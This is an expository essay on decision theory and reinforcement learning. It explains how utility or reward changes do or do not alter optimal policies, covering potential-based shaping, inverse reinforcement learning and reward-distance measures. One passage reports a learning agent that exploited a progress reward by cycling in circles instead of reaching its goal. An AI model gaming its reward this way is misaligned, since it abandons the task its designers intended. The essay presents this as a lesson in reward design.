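# How the optimal policy depends on the utility function, and when a small change of utility changes behaviour

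## Utility functions, policies and the best choice

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of choice under uncertainty in economics, and many philosophers treat it as an account of how a rational agent ought to choose. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, its utility, and takes the course of action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. If two such agents have the same beliefs and options but act differently, then (ties aside) their utilities must differ. However, some changes to an agent's utilities have no effect on what it does, while others that seem tiny reverse its choice.

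Here, an outcome is a complete description of the results of acting that the agent cares about. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery in which one outcome has probability 1.

### Where the numbers come from

Choosing under uncertainty requires more than a ranking of outcomes from best to worst. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose she values staying dry with her hands free at 10, staying dry with the umbrella at 5, and getting wet at 0. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should carry it. Now suppose the three values are 8, 4 and 2. The ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of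 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for carrying it, so she should leave it.

So the distances between utilities matter, and they need a clear meaning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave them one in 1944 by measuring utility through gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she is indifferent between the two. If she becomes indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

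This works only if her preferences among lotteries hang together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out four conditions, their axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes M at least as much as L, and N at least as much as M, then she likes N at least as much as L.
- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to her as M.
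- Independence: if she likes M at least as much as L, she still does after someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Her preferences determine this function once we choose a zero and a unit for the scale.

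Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, sketches a short proof. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and the worst, and its utility is the chance of the best outcome in that lottery. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if each outcome in a complicated lottery is replaced by its equivalent best-or-worst lottery. The result reduces to a single lottery between best and worst, in which the chance of the best outcome equals the expected utility of the original lottery. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome, she ranks lotteries by expected utility.

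The axioms can be disputed. Transitivity has a fairly strong defence, because a trader can offer an agent who violates it a series of exchanges, each of which she accepts, until she has paid to get back what she started with. Completeness seems less plausible when the options are very different from each other. Many people deny that any chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, which would violate continuity, but the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

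The best-known problem concerns the independence axiom and comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version with a hundred numbered tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. They also prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400, where all the other tickets pay nothing. If u is utility, preferring the sure $2,400 requires 0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0), once the 66 tickets that pay the same either way cancel out. Preferring the 33 tickets requires the opposite inequality. No utility function over sums of money satisfies both, so people with these preferences are not maximizing expected utility, and there is no utility function to perturb.

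Philosophers also disagree about what a utility function is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) contrasts realists, who think that utility corresponds to something like strength of desire, with formalists, who treat it as a convenient way to write down preferences. On the formalist view, changing an agent's utility function just means changing her preferences among lotteries. The mathematics of how the best choice varies with the function is the same on both views.

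### Policies and the optimal set

A policy is a full plan of action, which specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet. Given the agent's beliefs, a policy π leads to each outcome o with some probability p(o | π). These probabilities make up the policy's outcome distribution, and its expected utility is their weighted sum:

EU(π) = Σ p(o | π) × u(o), over all outcomes o.

Nothing about the policy enters this formula except its outcome distribution. Two quite different plans that lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities are equally good under every utility function. (If the agent cares how it gets somewhere, then the route belongs in the description of the outcome.)

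The formula is also linear in the outcome distribution. Suppose an agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability λ, then follows policy π after heads and policy ρ after tails. The probability of each outcome is λ times its probability under π plus (1 − λ) times its probability under ρ, so the expected utility is λEU(π) + (1 − λ)EU(ρ). This is a weighted average of the two policies' expected utilities, so the mixture can never beat the better of the two. Machina regards linearity in the probabilities as the theory's main empirical commitment, because the theory leaves the shape of the utility function almost entirely open.

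The optimal set, or argmax, contains every available policy with the highest expected utility. It has at least one member when the list of policies is finite, and more than one when policies tie for the highest expected utility.

The best policy depends on the utility function, the beliefs and the policies available. The walker who values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 should carry her umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6 and leave it at home when the chance is 0.4, even though her utilities are the same in both cases. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took such probabilities as given, but Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that if preferences among acts with uncertain results obey a longer list of axioms, they determine a single probability function as well as a utility function.

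Even a full set of probabilities may not determine the outcome distribution for each act, because decision theorists disagree about how an act bears on its outcomes. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor with a 90% record has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each outcome conditional on the act, which favours taking only the closed box. Causal decision theorists hold fixed the probability that the million is already there, so they take both boxes. The two groups can agree on the utility of every sum of money and still disagree about the best policy. Isolating the effect of utility therefore requires holding both the probabilities and the decision theory fixed.

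### Risky, Hedge and Safe

A small example shows most of what can happen. Outcome A is the best, with utility 1, outcome C is the worst, with utility 0, and outcome B has a utility b between them. By the holiday method, the agent finds B for certain as good as a gamble that gives A with probability b and C otherwise. The agent can choose from three policies. Risky gives A or C with probability 1/2 each. Safe gives B for certain. Hedge gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

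Their expected utilities are 0.5 for Risky, b for Safe and 0.3 + 0.5b for Hedge. Risky is therefore best when b is below 0.4, Hedge when b is between 0.4 and 0.6, and Safe when b is above 0.6.

Hedge is slightly better than tossing a fair coin to choose between Risky and Safe. The coin toss would give A, B and C with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Hedge moves 0.05 of probability from C to A, which raises expected utility by 0.05 whatever b is. Without that advantage, Hedge could never be the only best policy, because its expected utility would be the average of those of Risky and Safe. If Hedge were not available, the agent would switch directly from Risky to Safe at b = 0.5, so we need to know which policies are available to predict when behaviour changes.

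Machina draws lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle. In this example, the horizontal axis is the probability of C, the vertical axis is the probability of A, and the remaining probability goes to B. Safe is the point (0, 0), Hedge is (0.2, 0.3) and Risky is (0.5, 0.5). Because expected utility is linear, the points that an agent finds equally good lie on straight parallel lines, here with slope b/(1 − b), and the agent prefers lines further to the upper left. Raising b makes the lines steeper but doesn't move the three points. Hedge and Risky lie on the same line when the slope is 2/3 (b = 0.4), and Safe and Hedge do when it is 3/2 (b = 0.6).

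The uniform distance between two utility functions is the largest difference between them at any single outcome. If b rises from 0.58 to 0.62 and nothing else changes, the uniform distance is 0.04. The gap is the best policy's expected utility minus that of the next best, counting only the policies on the list and not mixtures of them.

| b | Risky | Hedge | Safe | Best policy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
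| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Risky | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Hedge | 0.05 |
| 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.58 | Hedge | 0.01 |
| 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 | Safe | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Safe | 0.10 |

Regret is the expected utility, measured by the true utility function, that an agent loses by following a policy that is optimal for a different one. Suppose b is 0.58 but the agent acts as if it were 0.62. It picks Safe, which is worth 0.58, over Hedge, which is worth 0.59, so the regret is 0.01. If b is 0.2 and the agent acts as if it were 0.7, it again picks Safe, which is now worth 0.2, over Risky, which is worth 0.5, so the regret is 0.3.

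All three measures are in units of utility, so their values are meaningful only once the scale is fixed. If the worst outcome, C, has utility 0 and the best, A, has utility 1, a regret of 0.01 is as bad as moving one percentage point of probability from A to C.

### Choice over many steps

The choice among Risky, Hedge and Safe is a single decision. Many problems involve a long series of decisions, each of which affects what the agent can do later, and the usual model for these is the Markov decision process. Farahmand (2025), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1). "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, without the earlier history. A policy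 picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Total utility is the discounted sum of rewards: the reward at the present step, plus γ times the next one, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on.

This is still expected utility theory. The outcome is the whole history of states and actions, and its utility is the discounted sum of rewards. Changing the reward function or the discount factor therefore changes the utility function.

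The agent must now judge an action by more than its immediate reward. The action's value is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state if the agent acts optimally from then on. In each state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest value. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. Its battery is high or low. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3.

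As an invented example, suppose searching brings in 2 cans a step on average, waiting brings in 1, a rescue carries a penalty of 3, and γ is 0.9. A search on a high battery runs it down to low half the time, and a search on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time. The best policy is then to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. With a low battery, recharging has a value of about 12.4, waiting 12.2 and searching 11.3. Recharging earns nothing immediately, but it has the highest value because a full battery lets the robot collect more cans later. If the penalty for a rescue were under about 0.76, searching would be best on a low battery too, even though the robot would often run flat.

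Changing the discount factor γ can also change behaviour, even when every reward stays the same. In an exercise in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an agent chooses between two loops of two steps each and repeats the chosen loop forever. The early loop gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, for a total discounted value of 1/(1 − γ²). The late loop gives 0 and then 2, for a total of 2γ/(1 − γ²). At γ = 0.9, the late loop is worth about 9.5 and the early loop about 5.3. At γ = 0, the late loop is worth 0 and the early loop 1. The two are equal at γ = 0.5, so the early loop is optimal below that value and the late loop above it.

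## Changes of utility that leave the best policy the same

An agent's choices stay the same if we multiply all its utilities by one positive number and then add one constant to all of them. Suppose v(o) = c × u(o) + k for every outcome o, with c > 0. This makes v a positive affine transformation of u. Since the probabilities of a policy's outcomes add up to 1,

EU_v(π) = Σ p(o | π) × (c × u(o) + k) = c × EU_u(π) + k.

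Every policy's expected utility changes in the same way, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The constant k cancels when we compare two policies, and gaps and regrets become c times as large. If A, B and C have utilities of 100, 58 and 0 instead of 1, 0.58 and 0, Hedge beats Safe by 1 instead of 0.01, but it is still the best policy.

Adding a constant and multiplying by a positive constant, alone or together, are the only changes to an agent's utility function that preserve her preferences among all lotteries, because those preferences determine everything about the function except its zero and its unit.

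As the umbrella example showed, a change of utility can keep the outcomes in the same order and still change the best policy. If b rises from 0.3 to 0.7, A is still the best outcome and C the worst, but the best policy changes from Risky to Safe. Squaring the utilities also keeps the order, but it turns 1, 0.7 and 0 into 1, 0.49 and 0, and the agent switches from Safe to Hedge. The order would be enough to determine the best policy if every policy led to one outcome for certain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues make the same point about learning rewards from a person's comparisons in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). If the person compares individual histories and never makes a mistake, her answers determine only the order of the histories, which is not enough to find the best policy when actions have uncertain results.

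### Potential-based shaping

In a Markov decision process, we can change the rewards a great deal while adding only a constant to their discounted sum. The simplest way is to add k to the reward at every step. If the process never ends, this adds k/(1 − γ) to the total for every policy. (If it can end, longer histories collect more of the bonus. An agent that loses 1 a step until it finishes a task, and gets nothing for finishing, will prefer never to finish if we add 2 to every step.)

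Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a much larger family of harmless changes. Give each state s any number Φ(s), its potential. Then, whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

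The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions.

In an invented two-step example with γ = 0.9, the agent goes left or right, collects one more reward, and stops. Going left gives rewards of 3 and then 2, while going right gives 0 and then 6. The starting state has a potential of 2, the state on the left has 10, and the state on the right and the final state have 0.

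| | First reward | Second reward | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, original | 3 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Right, original | 0 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Left, shaped | 10 | −8 | 2.8 |
| Right, shaped | −2 | 6 | 3.4 |

The first reward for going left rises from 3 to 10, but a lower reward at the second step more than cancels the increase. The totals for left and right both fall by 2, the potential of the starting state, so going right is still better by 0.6. The final state needs a potential of 0, because otherwise the total would include an extra term, γ^T Φ(s_T), that depends on when and where the process ends.

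Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, derives the result one state at a time by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the value of an action. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. The values under any policy shift by this same amount, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal, with the same regret.

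The usual reason for shaping is to help an agent learn by rewarding it for progress. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. In the two-step example, these values are 5.4 at the start, 2 on the left and 6 on the right. The shaped first rewards are −0.6 for left and 0 for right, and both second rewards are 0, so the agent can find the best policy from immediate rewards alone. Nobody knows the optimal values in advance, but Ng and colleagues found that rough guesses based on the distance to a goal substantially shortened learning.

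Rewards for progress that don't come from a potential can make it best never to finish. In an example of Klassen's, a cyclist loses 1 at every step and gets 100 for reaching a goal, with no discounting. Suppose we add 3 for every step towards the goal. The cyclist now gains 2 by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back, and so can gain 1 from each round trip forever. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal would also subtract 3 for each step back, so the cyclist would lose 2 on each round trip, as before the change. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a learning agent for cycling towards a goal without penalising it for cycling away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

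Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from positive scaling, any change that doesn't have the potential form can, in some environment, make a policy optimal that was suboptimal under the original utility. A designer who doesn't know how actions lead to states can therefore rely only on shaping and scaling to leave the best policy the same.

### What each kind of behaviour reveals

More changes of utility leave the best policy the same if we fix the environment, meaning the probabilities of moving between states. For example, when the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, it earns 2 if the battery lasts and −3 if someone has to rescue it, each with probability 1/2. Replacing both rewards with their average, −0.5, doesn't change the expected utility of any policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible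 next states while keeping the expected reward of each action the same. It also allows any change to the reward for a transition that never happens.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly which transformations preserve the set of optimal policies, the ranking of all policies, and the softmax policy. A softmax policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(value/temperature), so it favours better actions, and a higher temperature makes its choices more random.

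| Change to the rewards | Optimal policies | Ranking of all policies | Softmax policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | same | same | same |
| S′-redistribution | same | same | same |
| Multiplying by a positive number | same | same | usually changes |
| Making a suboptimal action worse | same | usually changes | changes |

Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if we can turn one into the other by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. They have the same softmax policy at a given temperature if and only if we can do this with shaping and redistribution alone. The condition for keeping the same optimal policies is much looser. We can choose any new value ψ(s) for each state, and then any rewards such that the expected reward plus γ times the expected ψ of the next state equals ψ(s) for the actions that were optimal before and is less than ψ(s)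 for all the others.

The condition is looser because the optimal policies depend only on which actions are best in each state, not on how far behind the others are. Hedge is the best policy at both b = 0.45 and b = 0.55, but second place changes. Risky has expected utility 0.5 in both cases and Safe has expected utility b, so Risky comes second at 0.45 and Safe comes second at 0.55. The full ranking also includes random mixtures of policies, which determine the relative distances between policies. At b = 0.45, for example, Risky is exactly as good as following Hedge with probability 2/3 and Safe with probability 1/3. As in the holiday method, these comparisons mean that only a positive affine change to the policies' expected utilities preserves the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate show that, except in a problem with one state and two actions, there are always reward functions with the same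 optimal policies but different rankings.

The softmax policy also depends on distances between values, but on their absolute size. The odds of taking one action rather than another are exp(difference in value/temperature). Shaping shifts the values of all the actions in a state equally, so it doesn't change the difference, but multiplying the rewards by 10 makes it 10 times as large. In the two-step example, right is better than left by 0.6, so at a temperature of 1 the agent goes right about 65% of the time, or about 99.8% if all the rewards are multiplied by 10. Raising the temperature to 10 would restore the original behaviour, so scaling matters only when the temperature is fixed.

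An observer inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour faces the same limits. Even with unlimited data, she can only narrow the rewards down to a set that would all produce that behaviour. Economists and statisticians call this partial identifiability. She learns more from an agent that makes mistakes than from a perfect one, provided she knows how the mistakes arise. A softmax agent chooses the worse of two actions less often when the difference in their value is larger, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how much better one action is than the other.

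What she learns may not carry over to a different environment. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A until A becomes unreachable, then goes to C, the user's least favourite. Even two reward functions that rank all policies identically in one environment can rank them differently in another. Suppose the can-collecting robot gets a better battery, so that a search on a low battery ends in a rescue only 10% of the time. With the original rewards of 2 and −3, such a search now earns 1.5 on average, and the robot should search instead of recharging. With the flat reward of −0.5, it should still recharge.

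### Distances that match behaviour

This makes it hard to say how far apart two utility functions are. Utilities of 1, 0.58 and 0 lead to the same choices as utilities of 100, 58 and 0, although the two differ by 99 at outcome A. Utilities of 0.001, 0.00058 and 0 differ by at most 0.002 from their negatives, which reverse every preference. In problems with many steps, shaping adds further differences that have no effect on behaviour. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that there are equivalent reward functions arbitrarily close to any given one, since we can add as small a multiple of a shaping term as we like. Adding a huge multiple instead gives an equivalent reward function that is far from the original.

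To get a useful distance, we should therefore put equivalent utility functions in the same standard form before comparing them. The example of Risky, Hedge and Safe does this by fixing the utility of C at 0 and of A at 1, so the distance between two utility functions is the difference in b.

Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance of this kind for reward functions, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It removes shaping by replacing the reward R(s, a, s′) with

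R(s, a, s′) − E[R(s, A, S′)] + γE[R(s′, A, S′)] − γE[R(S, A, S′)],

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random from fixed distributions. If we raise the potential of s by 1, the reward for leaving s falls by 1, but so does the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. If we raise the potential of s′ by 1, the first term rises by γ and the third falls by γ. The last term removes any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised reward functions over a chosen distribution of transitions, and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly opposed. Since correlation doesn't depend on scale, multiplying either reward function by a positive number has no effect.

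Gleave and colleagues proved that following the optimal policy for one reward function costs, by the standards of the other, at most

16K × ‖R‖ × D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true rewards, and K is large if either optimal policy often makes transitions that the chosen distribution rarely samples. Because EPIC takes no account of how the environment works, the same distance gives a bound in many environments.

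That generality has drawbacks. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward function on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values may be inaccurate. EPIC can also give the wrong answer for a particular environment. If two reward functions assign the same enormous reward to an impossible transition, they are almost perfectly correlated even if they differ on every possible one. The bound still holds, but ‖R‖ is too large for it to be useful.

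Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, fix the environment instead. Their method, Standardised Reward Comparison, compares two reward functions. It first removes shaping and S′-redistribution from each, for example by averaging each action's reward over the possible next states and using the value of each state under some fixed policy as a potential. It then divides each result by its size to remove scale, and measures the distance between the two standardised functions. This distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

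They also prove that the distance bounds regret from both sides. Suppose the second reward function ranks policy ρ at least as high as policy π. By the standards of the first, moving from π to ρ then costs at most

U × (best expected utility − worst expected utility) × distance,

where U is a constant for the environment. In the other direction, there are always two policies for which the loss is at least L times the same product, with L another positive constant. So a small distance guarantees that the worst possible loss is a small share of what is at stake, and a large distance guarantees that some change of policy which looks harmless or beneficial under the second function is costly under the first. Any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors. EPIC has neither property in this sense. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can guarantee a minimum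 regret in every environment, because in some environments actions make no difference and nothing the agent does can cost it anything.

The theorems don't give values for U and L, so a distance of 0.1 has no fixed meaning. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues therefore tested how well various distances track regret, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC, a modest improvement. Estimating the distance by sampling worked less well in a larger problem, a simulated robot arm. The estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the function and its negative was 1.7. The estimates still ranked the alternatives sensibly.

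A STARC distance is also stricter than necessary when only the optimal policy matters. It counts the loss from any policy change that the second reward function favours, including a change from one bad policy to another. For single decisions, the same standard distinguishes b = 0.45 from b = 0.55, although an agent with either utility function would choose Hedge.

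## Which policies are best for which utility functions

A policy's optimality region is the set of utility functions for which it is optimal. If A has utility 1 and C has utility 0, the region for Hedge runs from b = 0.4 to b = 0.6. Regions in larger problems have the same basic shape because expected utility is a weighted sum.

### Corners and cones

As in Machina's triangle, we can treat each outcome distribution as a point, this time with the probabilities of A, B and C as its coordinates. Hedge, for example, is (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). An agent that picks among the three policies at random can reach any mixture of their distributions, and these mixtures fill a triangle with the policies at its corners. With more policies and outcomes, the mixtures fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape that may have many dimensions.

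A utility function also has one number per outcome, so we can draw it as an arrow in the same space. To get a policy's expected utility, we multiply matching coordinates and add the results. The total is larger the further the policy's point lies in the arrow's direction, so the best policy is the point of the polytope furthest in that direction. If we slide a flat sheet, kept at right angles to the arrow, in the arrow's direction until it is about to leave the polytope, it usually touches only a single corner. If it touches a whole edge or face, all the policies there tie for best, including those at its corners.

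Now keep the corner fixed and turn the arrow. Hedge is optimal when it is at least as good as each of the others:

0.5u(B) ≥ 0.2u(A) + 0.3u(C), against Risky;

0.5u(B) ≤ 0.3u(A) + 0.2u(C), against Safe.

Each inequality cuts the space of utility functions in half along a flat boundary through zero. The utility functions that satisfy both form a cone, which means that the set contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two of them. So if two people both find Hedge best, it is also best for any weighted average of their utilities. Both inequalities can hold only if u(A) is at least u(C), so an agent that prefers C to A never finds Hedge optimal, however much it values B.

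If we fix u(C) at 0, we can plot the cones in a plane, with u(A) on the horizontal axis and u(B) on the vertical axis. They form three wedges that meet at the origin. Hedge is best in a thin wedge in the upper right, between the lines of slope 0.4 and 0.6. Safe is best above that wedge and Risky below it. On the left, where A is worse than C, the Safe and Risky wedges meet along a line of slope 0.5. Two policies tie for any utility function on the border between their wedges.

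### The inequalities for many-step problems

In a Markov decision process, visit frequencies take the place of outcome probabilities. A policy's visit frequencies are the discounted expected number of times it reaches each state and takes each action there. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) points out that a policy's value is the sum of each frequency multiplied by its reward, so value is linear in the frequencies. The visit frequencies of all policies again form a polytope. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state, so at least one deterministic policy is always optimal.

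The can-collecting robot has a cone of this kind. Suppose a successful search brings in x cans on average, waiting brings in w, and a rescue carries a penalty of p. With the same probabilities as before and γ = 0.9, searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one has a value of about 6.9x when the battery is high. Comparing each action with its alternatives shows that, for positive x, this policy is optimal exactly when

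w ≤ 0.62x and p ≥ 0.38x.

With x = 2, the limit on the penalty is 0.76, as found earlier, and waiting can bring in up to 1.24 cans before the best policy changes.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes every reward function that would make an observed policy optimal. This was the paper's first step in addressing inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) restates the result for rewards that depend only on the state.

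Let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P be the table of probabilities of moving between states under the policy π. The values V of the states under π satisfy V = R + γPV, because each state is worth its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Solving this gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if, in every state, its own action leads to next states at least as valuable on average as any other action does:

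[P(s) − P_a(s)] (I − γP)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every state s and every action a.

Here P(s) lists the probabilities of the next states when the agent follows π in s, and P_a(s) lists them when it takes action a instead. The reward in s cancels because the agent receives it whichever action it takes. With n states and k actions, there are n(k − 1) inequalities, all linear in R, so the reward functions that satisfy them form a cone. If rewards also depend on actions, the immediate rewards no longer cancel, and *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023) compares R(s, π(s)) + γP(s)V with R(s, a) + γP_a(s)V.

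The cone of reward functions that make the observed policy optimal always contains R = 0, which makes every policy optimal and so doesn't explain why the agent followed this one. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing a reward function for which the observed policy outperforms the other policies by as much as possible. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the observed behaviour is no evidence for that reward function over the others in the cone.

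### Any policy can be made optimal

If rewards can depend on actions, every policy's cone has nontrivial members, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove. For any policy π, they assign a reward of 0 to every action that π sometimes takes in the current state, and −1 to every other action. Following π then gives a total reward of 0. No policy can get more, because no reward is positive, so π is optimal.

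If π is deterministic and we judge policies from every starting state, π is also the only optimal policy, because any other action incurs a penalty of 1. If π randomises, every policy that takes only actions π might take in the same state does equally well.

The result fails if rewards can depend only on the state. Consider an agent in a world with two rooms. At each step, it can stay where it is or change rooms. No reward function on the rooms makes constant switching the only best policy. If one room has a higher reward, the agent does better to go there and stay. If the rewards are equal, all policies are equally good. A reward of −1 for staying put would make constant switching the only best policy, but that reward depends on the action.

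The polytope shows why. When rewards depend only on states, only the total number of visits to each state matters, not what the agent did there. This projects the polytope into a space with fewer dimensions, like a solid casting a flat shadow, and some of its corners land on an edge or in the middle of the projection. With γ = 0.9, constant switching from X produces the same average visits to each room as staying in X forever with probability 0.47 and moving to Y for good with probability 0.53. Its expected reward is therefore a weighted average of the rewards of those two policies, so it can't be higher than both.

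Komanduru and Honorio divide policies into three kinds by whether state rewards can make them optimal. Some are the only optimal policy for some rewards, some can tie for optimal but are never the only optimal policy, and some are not optimal for any non-zero rewards. The definition of the third kind needs to exclude all constant rewards, because giving every state the same non-zero reward makes every policy optimal.

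Even with rewards for actions, we can't always choose exactly which policies are optimal. Suppose a designer wants the agent to settle in one of the two rooms and doesn't mind which. Moving from X to Y must be as good as staying in X, and moving from Y to X as good as staying in Y. But then moving back and forth forever is just as good, so the designer can't rule it out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues analysed an environment with this structure and found that any reward function that gives three of the four deterministic policies the same value also gives it to the fourth. A utility function over whole histories could solve this problem by penalising the second move.

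They also found that only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies are possible. The four policies' visit frequencies lie in a plane, so a reward function amounts to a direction in that plane. As the direction turns through a full circle, each of the six pairs of policies changes order twice, which produces 12 rankings. Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove more generally that some sets of acceptable behaviours, and some orderings of behaviours, match no reward function of the usual kind. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 thesis, characterises which sets of deterministic policies can be optimal sets, and finds that these sets are the same at every discount factor.

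### Coherence and goal-directed behaviour

If every policy is optimal for some utility function, it may seem empty to say that an agent maximises utility. This mattered in a debate about advanced AI. According to coherence arguments, an agent that departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, a trader can charge an agent with circular preferences for a series of exchanges. Some writers inferred that advanced AI will be goal-directed because it would avoid such losses. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

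Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, argues that an agent can be coherent without being goal-directed. Whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks the resulting history above all others, so coherence rules out no behaviour, including behaviour that isn't goal-directed. For instance, a walker might carry her umbrella on odd dates and leave it at home on even dates, whatever the forecast. She maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which she does this and 0 to all others, but she isn't trying to stay dry or to keep her hands free.

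The argument is valid, and it is hard to dispute if a utility function can depend on anything. But allowing this also undermines the coherence arguments. An agent that pays to exchange Cardiff for Bangkok, Bangkok for Amsterdam and Amsterdam for Cardiff has wasted its money only if we assume that it cares about nothing but holidays and money. If its utility function covers whole histories, it may enjoy trading. Similarly, the people who violate expected utility theory in Allais's problem could satisfy it if their outcomes included the disappointment of winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400.

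The claim that an agent maximises some utility function can be tested and found false if we restrict what utility can depend on and require the same utility function to explain several choices. Suppose an agent prefers A to C, and its utility depends only on which of the outcomes A, B and C occurs. If it chooses Risky from all three policies, then b is at most 0.4, so it must choose Hedge over Safe when Risky is no longer available. If it chooses Safe instead, no utility function on these outcomes explains both choices.

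Observing an agent in several environments helps for the same reason. A utility function that only rewards the agent for what it did in the first environment may give the wrong prediction in the second. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents whose choices include a fixed amount of randomness, like the softmax agents described earlier. They show that observing such an agent act on the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can reveal those rewards up to a constant.

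We can also require the utility function to be simple. In general, a utility function that rewards an agent for following its policy has to list what the policy does in every state, so it is as long as the policy and predicts nothing new. A short utility function, such as the number of cans collected, can explain behaviour in thousands of states and predict it in new ones. Simplicity isn't enough on its own, because an agent that always turns left maximises a very simple utility function, a reward of −1 for ever turning right. To infer goals from coherence, we also need to assume that utility depends on results in the world.

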